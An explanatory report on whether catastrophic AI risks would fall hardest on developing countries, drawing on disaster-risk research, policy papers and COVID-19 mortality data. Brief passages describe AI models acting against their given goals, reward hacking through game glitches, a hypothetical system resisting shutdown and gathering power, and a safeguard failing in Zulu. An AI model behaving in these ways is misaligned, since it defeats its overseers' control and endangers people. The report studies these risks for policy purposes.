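# Would catastrophic AI risks fall hardest on developing countries? The argument and its record in negotiations

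## What does it mean for an AI catastrophe to fall hardest on poorer countries?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to very large disasters, such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help or a cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks and power stations. Some researchers, diplomats and UN officials argue that such disasters would do the most harm in poorer countries, which are less able to absorb a shock. In this argument from exposure, they conclude that poorer countries share an interest in the safety of the most advanced AI systems, although these countries build almost none of them.

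"Developing countries" here means those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, based on gross national income per person. The Bank revises the list every July. The 2026 edition covers 218 economies, six of which moved up a group, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). The high-income threshold is now $14,375 per person. China's figure was $14,230, according to Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high income group*, so one of the two leading builders of advanced AI still counts as a developing country. *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the list kept by ACPE, an American accreditor of pharmacy schools, puts India in the lower-middle-income group and Barbados in the high-income group. Many writers on the subject prefer "Global South" or "Global Majority", terms with no fixed list of members.

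### Who builds frontier AI and who uses it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Stanford HAI later raised the American figure to 59 and the Chinese one to 35. Of these seven places, only China is not high-income. The count is a rough guide, since the database's curators pick models by hand and include some for their historical significance or citations. They also include models that are not at the frontier, which probably makes the field look less concentrated than it is.

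AI hardware is also concentrated in the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15% (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models). It estimates that by the end of that year five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated computing power behind frontier models by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

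Most other countries use what these companies make. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, a connection to the developer's own service. A ministry or start-up abroad that uses one depends on the developer's terms. Others run open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. A large share of humanity uses neither. A 2024 article in The Conversation put the number of people without an internet connection at 2.6 billion.

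This division affects what each government can do about the risks. Frontier safety covers measures aimed at the most capable models, such as testing before release, independent evaluation, incident reporting and limits on development or access. The governments that host the developers can impose these measures directly. Most developing countries can only ask for them, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has found that many countries cannot assess advanced systems at all. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the capacity to assess and manage AI risks "remains deeply uneven". He added that ordinary systems can also do harm when people deploy them without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

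### The catastrophes at issue

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, national collapse or lasting loss of self-government. Much of what people in developing countries fear from AI is less severe. The article in The Conversation, which drew on a task force of specialists from the Americas, Africa and Asia, discussed biased algorithms, surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers at length but did not mention pandemics.

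Two of the catastrophes in the argument from exposure begin with misuse. Someone might use an AI system to make and release a dangerous pathogen, or to break into the computers that run hospitals and electricity grids. Specialists use the term "uplift" for the extra ability the system gives such a person compared with other tools. Mass job loss could happen without any ill will, if employers find AI cheaper than workers. Economists who study it speak of job exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks AI could do or change. This differs from exposure to a disaster, because a worker whose tasks change may become more productive and better paid.

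Concentrated power means that a few companies or governments could gain such a large economic or military lead from AI that other states can no longer refuse them anything. Loss of control, finally, means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. In the interview with Goldberg, Gill said that the UN and Barbados called a special summit on AI safety for November 2026 because of concern over milder incidents, in which models hacked into websites and took actions that didn't match the goals people had given them.

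### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and resilience

Disaster researchers have a standard way to analyze claims about who suffers most, which is to separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide from the UN's disaster-reduction office, defines risk as the result of a hazard interacting with the exposure and vulnerability of people and places. The hazard is the harmful event or process, natural or man-made. Exposure is how much is in its path, and vulnerability is how badly the people and places there would be harmed. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard with nothing exposed to it, while a city of well-built towers has enormous exposure to an earthquake but may have low vulnerability.

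GFDRR's *Unbreakable* (2016), a policy note from a disaster-recovery partnership that the World Bank manages, gives each term a quantity. Hazard becomes the probability of the event, exposure the population and assets in the affected area, and vulnerability the value lost when the event strikes an asset. In simplified form:

*expected loss = probability of the event × value in its path × fraction of that value lost*

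The fourth term is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, which determines how much a given loss hurts. A family with savings and insurance replaces a ruined roof within weeks, while a family without them may sell its livestock or take a child out of school. GFDRR estimated that natural disasters destroy assets worth $327 billion a year across 117 countries, and that the damage to well-being equals a $520 billion fall in consumption. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) simulated losses in 132 countries and found a larger gap, with each dollar of lost assets hurting as much, on average, as a two-dollar drop in national consumption spread evenly over everyone. The poorest fifth of each country's people bore 9% of the asset losses and 33% of the losses in well-being.

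The name "argument from exposure" is therefore imprecise. The argument's proponents rely mainly on vulnerability and resilience, and poorer countries may well be less exposed, in the strict sense, to some AI disasters than rich ones are.

Applied to AI, the formula also separates two kinds of remedy. Frontier safety work reduces the hazard by making it less likely that a dangerous model exists or reaches the wrong hands. A developing country can reduce its own vulnerability by training nurses or backing up its tax records, whatever happens in California or Beijing. The formula's weak point is the probability term, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the record of past floods. Countries can still be ranked without that number if the hazard is the same for all of them, as it roughly is with a virus that spreads everywhere. But when attackers choose their targets, the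 ranking needs a probability for each country, because a rich country may attract more attacks than a poor one.

### Three meanings of "hardest"

For a disaster to fall hardest on a country can mean that the country has the most deaths or losses in total, that it loses the largest share of its population or economy, or that it recovers most slowly. *Resilience Pays* (2025), the latest global assessment from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), shows that the first two measures can give very different results. In 2023 disasters cost North America $69.57 billion, or 0.23% of its output. Micronesia lost $4.3 billion, about a sixteenth as much, but this was 46.1% of its output, a share about 200 times as large as North America's.

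Disasters kill people at a higher rate in poorer countries. Among people living in areas that disasters struck after 2000, an average of 130 per million died in low-income countries and 18 per million in high-income ones, according to UNDRR's *Economic losses, poverty & disasters*. Because this comparison counts only people in the affected areas, exposure is roughly equal, and most of the sevenfold difference must come from vulnerability or from the severity of the events. The World Bank's *Rethinking Resilience* suggests that severity and frequency explain less of the difference than vulnerability does. Disasters have struck rich and poor countries at roughly the same rate since 1960, but the death toll of each can be six times as high in the poorer ones. Data on economic losses are less reliable. UNDRR found that low-income countries reported losses for only 13% of their disasters between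 1998 and 2017, compared with 53% for high-income countries, so totals based on these reports will understate what the poorest countries lose.

Middelanis and colleagues found that low-income countries take 56% longer to recover than high-income ones and lose 67% more well-being per dollar of damage. In the worst cases, recovery takes far longer. After Ethiopia's famine of 1984–85, most households with few assets took a decade to restore their herds, according to GFDRR.

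Which country a single event hits hardest can depend on which of the three meanings is used, as an example with two invented countries shows. Country A is poor, with 100 million people and a yearly output of $200 billion. Country B is rich, with 2 million people and a yearly output of $100 billion. The same cyberattack strikes both. Only a tenth of A's economy depends on the computers under attack, but A has few specialists and bad backups, so 30% of that tenth stops working. Half of B's economy depends on them, but B's engineers limit the stoppage to 10% of that half.

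| | Country A (poor) | Country B (rich) | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (share of output that depends on the systems) | 10% | 50% | |
| Vulnerability (fraction of that output lost) | 30% | 10% | |
| Total loss, at a yearly rate | $6 billion | $5 billion | A |
| Loss as a share of output | 3% | 5% | B |
| Time to recover | 5 years | 1 year | A |

A loses more in total and takes longer to recover, while B loses a larger share of its output at first. Counting recovery time can reverse which of them loses the larger share. If output recovers in a straight line, A loses the equivalent of 7.5% of one year's output over its five-year recovery, and B loses 2.5% over its one-year recovery.

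The total is the least useful of the three measures for the argument from exposure, because it mostly reflects a country's size. India would lose more people than Belgium in almost any pandemic, even with excellent hospitals. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) write in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that risks are likely to fall "disproportionately" on states with fewer resources to absorb shocks. This is a claim about shares and recovery, so evidence on those two measures should decide it.

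None of the three meanings applies in the most extreme case. If AI systems escaped control and killed everyone, every country would lose the same fraction of its population and none would recover. Poorer countries would have a strong reason to prevent that, but no stronger than any other country's.

### Why poverty alone does not settle the ranking

Country A loses a smaller share of its output because less of its economy is online. If it doubled the share of its economy that runs on the same systems without defending them better, it would lose 6% of its output and be worse off than B in every sense. Real developing countries are moving online now, many with weak defences. Gill, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, cited a World Bank count of 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Some of that gap reflects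 the small number of low-income countries, but there are about two dozen of them, so they have only about one team for every four countries.

The terms combine differently for other risks, so the net effect has to be worked out for each one. Having few computers doesn't protect a country's people from a pandemic, because a virus can spread without an internet connection. Where few people have desk jobs, AI can replace fewer workers at first, but those it does replace may have no unemployment benefits. A country's standing on one term also doesn't reveal its standing on another. Middelanis and colleagues found no correlation between resilience and either exposure or vulnerability to natural hazards.

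The record of floods and earthquakes helps with only part of that work. Its lessons on resilience probably carry over best, since savings, insurance and social protection shield people against many kinds of shock, as GFDRR points out. Its lessons on vulnerability carry over badly. Poor people are nearly twice as likely as the average person to live in fragile dwellings, which matters in a storm but not in a malware attack. Most natural disasters are also local, so the rest of the world can send help. If a catastrophe struck everywhere at once, the usual donors would be busy at home, so the figures on recovery may overstate how well the poorest countries would recover.

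### The development-first view

Proponents of the argument from exposure are mostly trying to persuade people who hold a development-first view, on which access to AI and economic growth should come before restrictions on advanced models. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, argued for access at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, saying that AI "must become a tool for inclusion and empowerment, particularly for the Global South" (DPI Guyana, *Jagdeo joins global leaders in New Delhi*, 2026). People who hold this view worry that poorer countries will miss the benefits of AI or remain customers permanently. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) reports that AI companies took 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, and that less than 1% of AI investment went to social impact. Wiaterek and colleagues describe, and reject, the resulting narrative that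 attention to safety delays adoption and so deprives these countries of part of the gains.

Someone who takes the development-first view can accept the disaster formula and use it to support that view, because growth is itself a protection. Middelanis and colleagues found that a 10% rise in output per person goes with a gain of 0.9 percentage points in resilience. The gain comes indirectly, through more formal employment, wider access to banking and broader social protection, and a government could pursue some of these before its country is rich. Even so, a limit on AI that slowed growth in a poor country would leave that country somewhat less able to survive the next shock, whether or not AI caused the shock.

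## Who makes the argument, and how does it run?

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, gives one of the fullest statements of the argument from exposure. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it in December 2024. Abungu and colleagues define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. Their definition of the Global South includes more than 130 countries but not China, Hong Kong, Macau or Singapore.

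Most of the paper pairs a harm that AI could cause with a weakness that many developing countries share. Its precedent is Myanmar, where internet access rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. Over those years, social media spread useful information but also hate speech that inflamed ethnic violence. Abungu and colleagues expect AI to arrive in a similar way, built abroad for other societies and reaching governments that already have more urgent problems.

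### The grounds and the evidence for them

The economic case starts from cheap labour, which many developing countries have relied on to build export industries. If AI can do the work, companies in rich countries may bring it home and automate it. Abungu and colleagues expect this to begin with IT services and telemarketing, much of which these companies have moved abroad, and to reach factory work once AI can run capable robots. Most of the profits would go to the countries that build the systems rather than those that lost the exports. This argument rests mainly on economic theory, above all the work of Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, along with press reports on outsourcing. There is no estimate of how many jobs would be lost. Abungu and colleagues accept that rich countries could lose jobs in the same way, but they think poorer ones are in more danger because labour has long been their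 main advantage in trade.

The evidence on armed conflict is mostly about where wars already happen. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. AI could make such wars more frequent and more deadly. Leaders who send autonomous weapons risk fewer of their own soldiers and so face less opposition at home, small groups could mount attacks that once took an army, and an error in an automated system could set off a rapid exchange of strikes. The paper also counts AI-designed biological weapons as a conflict risk. Its examples of AI in combat come mostly from well-equipped forces, Israel's in Gaza and Russia's in Ukraine, so one could object that militias in poor countries won't have the computers or the expertise. The paper's reply is that foreign states will supply the weapons, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have allegedly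 done in Sudan, and that smuggling and falling prices will spread them further. This is plausible, since drones have spread the same way, but it concerns the hazard more than these countries' vulnerability.

Governments could also use AI to watch and censor whole populations, to send dissidents threats automatically, and to break up protests with weapons that will carry out any order. Abungu and colleagues consider developing countries especially vulnerable because many have a recent history of dictatorship and few checks on the state. Only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship in 1977, and about 25 of 45 African countries lived under one-party or military rule at some point between 1960 and 1980. Many countries have no data-protection law or struggle to enforce the one they have, and their courts and civil society groups often lack money or independence. This is one of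 the better-supported parts of the paper, because there are already reports of AI surveillance of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The inference from history is weaker. Abungu and colleagues call it "infinitely likely" that officials will feel emboldened to act as earlier rulers did, but they also describe the wave of democratisation in these countries since the 1970s.

The claim that people in developing countries would be easier to manipulate relies on surveys in which they express more trust in AI, or in technology generally, than people in rich countries do. People in developing countries have also had less schooling on average, and one study links less schooling to belief in scientific misinformation. The paper infers that a persuasive AI system with a lot of personal information about its users would have more success in developing countries. This inference is shaky.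 One of the surveys found high trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, but the paper doesn't count China as part of the Global South. The literacy figures (66% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa, 89% worldwide) come from a safari company's website. Trust in a technology is also only an indirect measure of how easily it could deceive someone.

Most of the evidence for cultural subordination comes from tests of existing models. Language models learn from internet text that over-represents some parts of the world, and their answers to psychological tests most resemble those of people in rich Western democracies. Developers then adjust a model by having people rate its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the raters' own values affect their ratings. Abungu and colleagues cite a study which found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave markedly more secular answers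 than its predecessor, GPT-3, and attributed the shift to this step. They doubt that further training on local data would help much, because it would leave the model's basic judgements of right and wrong in place. But the spread of Western assumptions through software is not a catastrophic risk, and the argument from exposure does not depend on it.

The last danger in the paper is that AI systems could pursue goals their makers did not intend. Training rewards a system for behaviour that people approve of, but people sometimes approve by mistake. A system can also find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, as one did when it won a game by exploiting glitches. A much more capable system with a badly specified goal might resist shutdown and gather resources and power, and very many people could die. Abungu and colleagues argue that mass death in poorer countries would be "particularly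 unjust" if richer countries had built the technology and taken most of the benefits, but they don't claim that a larger share of the population would die there. They add that human extinction would conflict with the care for future generations that they find in the traditions of many communities in these countries. This part of the argument therefore supports a common interest in frontier safety and a complaint about fairness.

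Abungu and colleagues think that developing countries mostly can't protect themselves at home, and so have reason to care how other countries build AI. People can reach a blocked online model through a virtual private network, and some get past even China's firewall. A government could try to slow down the computers that run the model, but it may not know which data centres to target, and these may be abroad. The authors also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own country. They therefore want governments to act while the technology is still in development. They recommend expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, national policies that cover its risks, and coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. They do not ask for a pause or any specific limit on frontier models. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders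 Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, had already examined how much leverage such countries have.

### Whether resilience would spread in time

Specialists in AI policy often propose resilience as the answer to dangers that regulation fails to stop. They reason that some harmful models will get past any set of rules, so hospitals, banks and power companies should prepare to withstand attacks and repair the damage. One version of the argument from exposure replies to this proposal. Its proponents accept that preparation is useful, but argue that preparation in the countries that build frontier AI does not excuse an incautious release, because people will also use the model in countries that have not prepared. They expect that in 2030 most developing countries will still lack the institutions to adapt.

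The pessimism comes from what adaptation requires. To recover from a cyberattack, a country needs engineers who can restore a hospital's records or restart a power grid. Responding to an engineered disease takes clinics, clean water, vaccination plans and supply chains that keep working when many workers are ill. A government also has to know how people within its borders use AI, and it helps if its officials can reach a developer at short notice. Most of this also depends on trusted, competent ministries, which are hard to build quickly even with money.

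Proponents illustrate the danger with scenarios. In one, a poor region sets up a digital banking system, and rivals with AI hacking tools rob it until the founders give up and people go back to cash. The region later buys a secure system from a foreign company and comes to depend on it. In another, insurgents in a new democracy use a foreign model to spread false stories in hundreds of local languages. Many citizens have only just come online, and the government has no contacts at technology companies. The government responds with force and comes to resemble the regime it replaced.

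Protection might spread faster than this. Some measures are fairly simple, like the airport security that most countries adopted after the attacks of September 2001. Others are hard to invent but easy to copy. If one country found a reliable way to watermark AI-generated text and images, the rest could use it almost at once. Companies in rich countries could also sell finished defences. A proponent can answer that no simple measure looks sufficient against a biological attack or a serious cyberattack, and that most adaptation needs infrastructure, which is much harder to copy than code. A proponent can also object that bought defences would leave the buyer dependent on American or Chinese suppliers. That is a real drawback, but this answer is weaker, because a dependent country may still be protected.

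One prediction is also unlikely to hold for every developing country. India could probably adapt in ways that the Democratic Republic of Congo could not. In some of the poorest places, so few people may have the skills to misuse a model that local misuse would be rare, although outsiders could still attack. The year 2030 is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement. The World Bank counted just six computer incident response teams in low-income countries, which makes the prediction credible for cyberattacks on the poorest states but is weak evidence for middle-income countries such as Brazil.

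### Versions for policy readers

Shorter essays address the argument to particular institutions. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) wrote *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* for the Africa AI Council, a new body that grew out of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. Brookings, an American think tank, published the brief in May 2025. They write in the summary that the effects of advanced AI are "expected to be disproportionally more severe in Africa", but in the main text only that they "may be". Their evidence concerns existing systems. Language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. These are serious faults in the safeguards, but they don't show whether a catastrophe would harm Africa more than other places. They ask the council to convene an expert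 working group and then set up a permanent task force to check models and advise governments, because many African countries would take too long to build this capacity alone.

Three months earlier, Brookings had published *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, in which Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) argue that countries left out of talks on frontier AI become more vulnerable to it. Thailand and Vietnam were not at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, though Singapore chaired a session there. Their main example is online fraud. Hundreds of thousands of people work in the region's scam centres, many of them victims of trafficking, and AI lets a scammer imitate voices and hold many conversations at once. Ee and Kraprayoon expect the region to feel the harm most because many of its countries have weaker cyber defences than North America and Europe. However, their only figure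 for losses is the $3.5 billion that Americans lost to these networks in 2023, which is weak support for the idea that poorer countries would suffer most. The figure fits their appeal to the self-interest of rich countries, as does their warning that criminals anywhere can exploit a safeguard that fails in Thai.

By September 2026 the argument included more specific demands. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on development in Africa, opens *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, in the Mail & Guardian, with the call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for developers to slow down. Anthropic had also documented attackers using its Claude models in increasingly complex stages of cyber operations, so Ohemeng-Boamah could cite misuse that had already happened. He writes that countries in Africa and the wider Global South mostly consume frontier models, yet "may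 bear a disproportionate share of the risks", a concern that some UN officials share. He lists fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, disruption of jobs and automated decisions based on foreign assumptions. He does not mention pandemics, and he calls apocalyptic claims unproven. He supports the claim of disproportionate risk only briefly, by saying that many of these governments are at a disadvantage in regulators, computing power and incident response.

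His proposals are much closer to frontier safety than those of Abungu and colleagues. He wants developing countries to press at the UN for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, compatible safety tests, independent evaluators with real access to models, and emergency powers to suspend a system. He also wants funding for regulators and a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories.

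In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, Tombe and Kilungu likewise describe Africa as more exposed to harm and short of influence, but they stress regional and national measures. Other writers base the argument on political power. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a forum essay, predicts that small groups will first use frontier AI to seize power in countries that use it but do not produce it, where the safeguards that protect Americans do not apply. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* extends the danger to every country without its own frontier AI, assuming that progress continues and American developers take most of the gains. If that is right, Germany could end up in the same position as Ghana, and the important division would be between countries that build frontier AI and those that do not.

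### Authors and funders

A small, connected group of people makes the argument at length. Cecil Abungu, according to his LawAI staff profile, is a doctoral student at Cambridge who studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and coordinates the ILINA Program. When the CIGI paper appeared, Marie Victoire Iradukunda was a law student at Harvard and a former ILINA fellow, and Raqda Sayidali was an undergraduate at Strathmore University and an ILINA researcher. Aquila Hassan worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Duncan Cass-Beggs, formerly head of strategic foresight at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ran CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative. Joanna Wiaterek co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, a charity that tries to reconcile wide access to AI with security. Chinasa Okolo, a former Brookings fellow, founded the research organisation Technecultura. Shaun Ee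 and Jam Kraprayoon worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Some of the money comes from donors who aim to prevent global catastrophes. CIGI has had support from its founder, Jim Balsillie, and from the governments of Canada and Ontario. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended $300,000 for CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, according to its grant page, *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative*. It recommended a further $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The fellowship covered effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Open Philanthropy does not describe either grant as payment for the CIGI paper. In *ILINA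 Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the charity-funding site Manifund, the ILINA Program sought money for stipends of $12,000 each for African researchers to study existential risk from AI. Brookings discloses only that it has a diverse array of funders.

None of this is evidence against the argument, and several of the people who make it come from the countries they write about. But Abungu wrote or co-wrote three of the texts discussed here, so there is less independent agreement among the texts than their number suggests. The texts also show what some researchers think, and governments may think differently.

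### The argument in numbered premises

The texts differ in emphasis, and no one of them states every step. Put together, they give roughly this argument:

1. AI systems that match or surpass people at most economically valuable work are likely to exist soon, perhaps by the early 2030s. (Empirical)
2. Such systems could cause or worsen pandemics, cyberattacks, mass job loss, war and repression, or could escape human control. (Empirical)
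3. These events would harm a larger share of people in developing countries, or set those countries back for longer. (Empirical)
4. Developing countries cannot protect themselves well enough by measures at home, or cannot do so in time. (Empirical)
5. Frontier safety measures would make the events less likely or less severe, and developing countries can help to bring such measures about. (Empirical)
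6. A government ought to protect its people from catastrophe even when the probability is uncertain. (Normative)
7. The protection is worth more than any growth or access to AI that the measures would cost. (Partly empirical, because someone has to estimate both sides, and partly normative, because someone has to decide how much present poverty counts against a future disaster)
8. Therefore developing countries have reason to support frontier safety. (Conclusion)

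The complaint about injustice belongs to a separate argument. Its normative premise is that people who build and profit from a dangerous technology should not impose the risk on others who had no say, and its conclusion places a duty on AI companies and the states that host them. A developing country could make that complaint without deciding that limits on frontier AI were in its own interest.

Abungu and colleagues focus mostly on the second and third premises. They say less about the fifth, and they don't attempt the cost-benefit comparison in the seventh, which someone who puts development first is most likely to dispute.

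The argument takes its name from the third premise, but the conclusion could hold without that premise. A country has reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill 2% of its people even if its neighbour would lose 3%. The comparison adds a reason not to leave the matter to the countries that build frontier AI. If a disaster would harm the United States or China less than it would harm Malawi, their governments may accept a level of risk that is too high for Malawi. If the risk threatened all of them equally, Malawi would still want frontier safety, but it could more reasonably expect the United States and China to want the same amount.

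## Would an AI-assisted pandemic kill a larger share of people in poorer countries?

COVID-19 is the best available test of whether a pandemic would kill a larger share of people in poorer countries, and the result was mixed. The poorest countries appear to have lost a smaller share of their people than middle-income countries did, largely because their populations are young and the virus mainly killed old people. But the poorest countries had worse medical care and waited much longer for vaccines, so a pathogen that killed people of all ages at similar rates would probably kill the largest share of people there.

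### What AI adds to the hazard

The main fear about AI and biology is that AI could give untrained people skills that until now only trained biologists have had. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, outperform experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the models help in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus.

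Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a gap that could easily be chance. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any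 single AI model.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Companies have released much more capable models since, and a trained biologist, who can spot a model's mistakes, may gain more from it than a novice. But a real attempt would be harder than the study's tasks, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

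AI companies also set thresholds for this risk. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the AI model. OpenAI's definition is similar. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI took a comparable step with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Both companies described these decisions as precautions.

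Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, which is some evidence that the precaution was taken before the danger arose. But the trial provides little evidence about the models of 2026, and a company's filters do not restrict someone who runs an open-weight model.

The size of the uplift matters less for who would suffer most, since a virus that spreads worldwide is roughly the same hazard for every country. A country's ability to stop people from misusing AI affects who suffers mainly when an outbreak stays local. A Brookings essay on open-access AI describes Africa as ill-equipped to enforce safeguards against AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but it gives the point one sentence and cites only an ILINA Program article, so it is not much evidence that local attacks are more likely there.

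### Who died of COVID-19

Official COVID-19 death counts are unreliable for poorer countries, many of which tested few people and do not register every death. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* reports the highest infection and death rates in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, but it also reports evidence that the official figures for low-income and lower-middle-income countries are much too low.

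Excess deaths are a better measure. They are deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died of something else because hospitals were full. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that there were 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021. It attributed 4% of them to low-income countries, which have about 9% of the world's people, and 15% to high-income countries, which have about 16%. Lower-middle-income countries had 53% of the deaths but only about two-fifths of the people. Upper-middle-income countries had the remaining 28%, somewhat less than their share of the population.

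On these figures, the worst-hit group was poor but not the poorest. India accounted for almost a third of the world total, though its government rejected the estimate. The figure for low-income countries is even less certain, because the WHO had to model deaths in countries without usable death records. Still, low-income countries would have lost as large a share of their people as rich countries only if their true toll was about twice the estimate.

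Many specialists had expected sub-Saharan Africa to suffer most from COVID-19 because of its poverty and weak health systems, as Colebunders and Siewe Fodjo (2022) recall in *COVID-19 in Low and Middle Income Countries*. The region seems instead to have been less severely affected than the United States and Europe. Peru, South Africa, Brazil and India, all middle-income countries, had high mortality.

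### Survival at the same age

A country's death toll depends on how many people caught the virus, how old they were, and how well doctors could treat them. To separate these factors, epidemiologists use the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. They estimate infections by testing a sample of the population for antibodies, then divide deaths by that estimate. Comparing these rates by age shows whether an infected person in a poorer country was more likely to die than an infected person of the same age in a richer one.

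*Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) reviewed antibody surveys of representative samples in developing countries, conducted before most of these countries had vaccines. It found that infected people of any given age were about twice as likely to die as those in high-income countries. Across the whole population, about 0.5% of infected people died, similar to the rate in high-income countries, because younger populations roughly cancelled out the effect of worse access to care.

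Levin and colleagues also found that in most of these places older people caught the virus about as often as younger adults. Richer countries protected older people better, a difference that *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden* also reports. A grandmother who shares two rooms with her working children cannot easily avoid them, so poverty can raise the death toll even before anyone needs a hospital.

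Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, found a similar pattern for younger adults. They estimated fatality rates for New York City in the spring of 2020 and compared them with published rates for Mexico, Brazil and several places in Europe. The rate fell as income rose among people under 65, who make up the great majority of the population in poorer countries, but income made no clear difference among older people. But the comparison covers only a handful of populations, and New York, a rich city, had higher rates among people under 65 than most of the others.

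A much larger analysis points the other way. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) combined 2,073 antibody surveys from 53 countries with estimates of the true number of COVID-19 deaths in a statistical model that predicted fatality rates for 190 countries and territories. The age-adjusted estimates for July 2020 were high in Peru (0.91%) and Mexico (0.72%), but also in Portugal (0.85%) and Spain (0.75%). Countries in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa generally had the lowest rates. Uganda's rate was 0.35%, compared with 0.52% in the United States.

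Part of this could be real. Obesity and diabetes make COVID-19 more dangerous, and they are less common in many poor countries. Outbreaks in care homes, which few poor countries have, may also have raised the rates in some rich ones. But the African estimates depend heavily on the model. Those for Burundi, Malawi, Rwanda and Uganda are all between 0.347% and 0.350%, which probably reflects the model's assumptions about the region more than measurements from the four countries. Malawi's uncertainty range, 0.16% to 0.67%, also overlaps with the American one.

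Earlier forecasts had the same gap in the data. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities and health system* (2020), Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues started from death rates in rich countries and adjusted them for age, sex and existing illnesses. They estimated fatality rates of 0.11% for western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% for the high-income countries of Asia and the Pacific. They called the figures for poorer countries lower bounds, since the method assumed advanced hospitals. The Center for Global Development describes a correction for this, based on how often young children die of influenza in richer and poorer countries. For the five African countries with the largest confirmed epidemics at the time, the corrected fatality rates were about twice Imperial College London's estimates.

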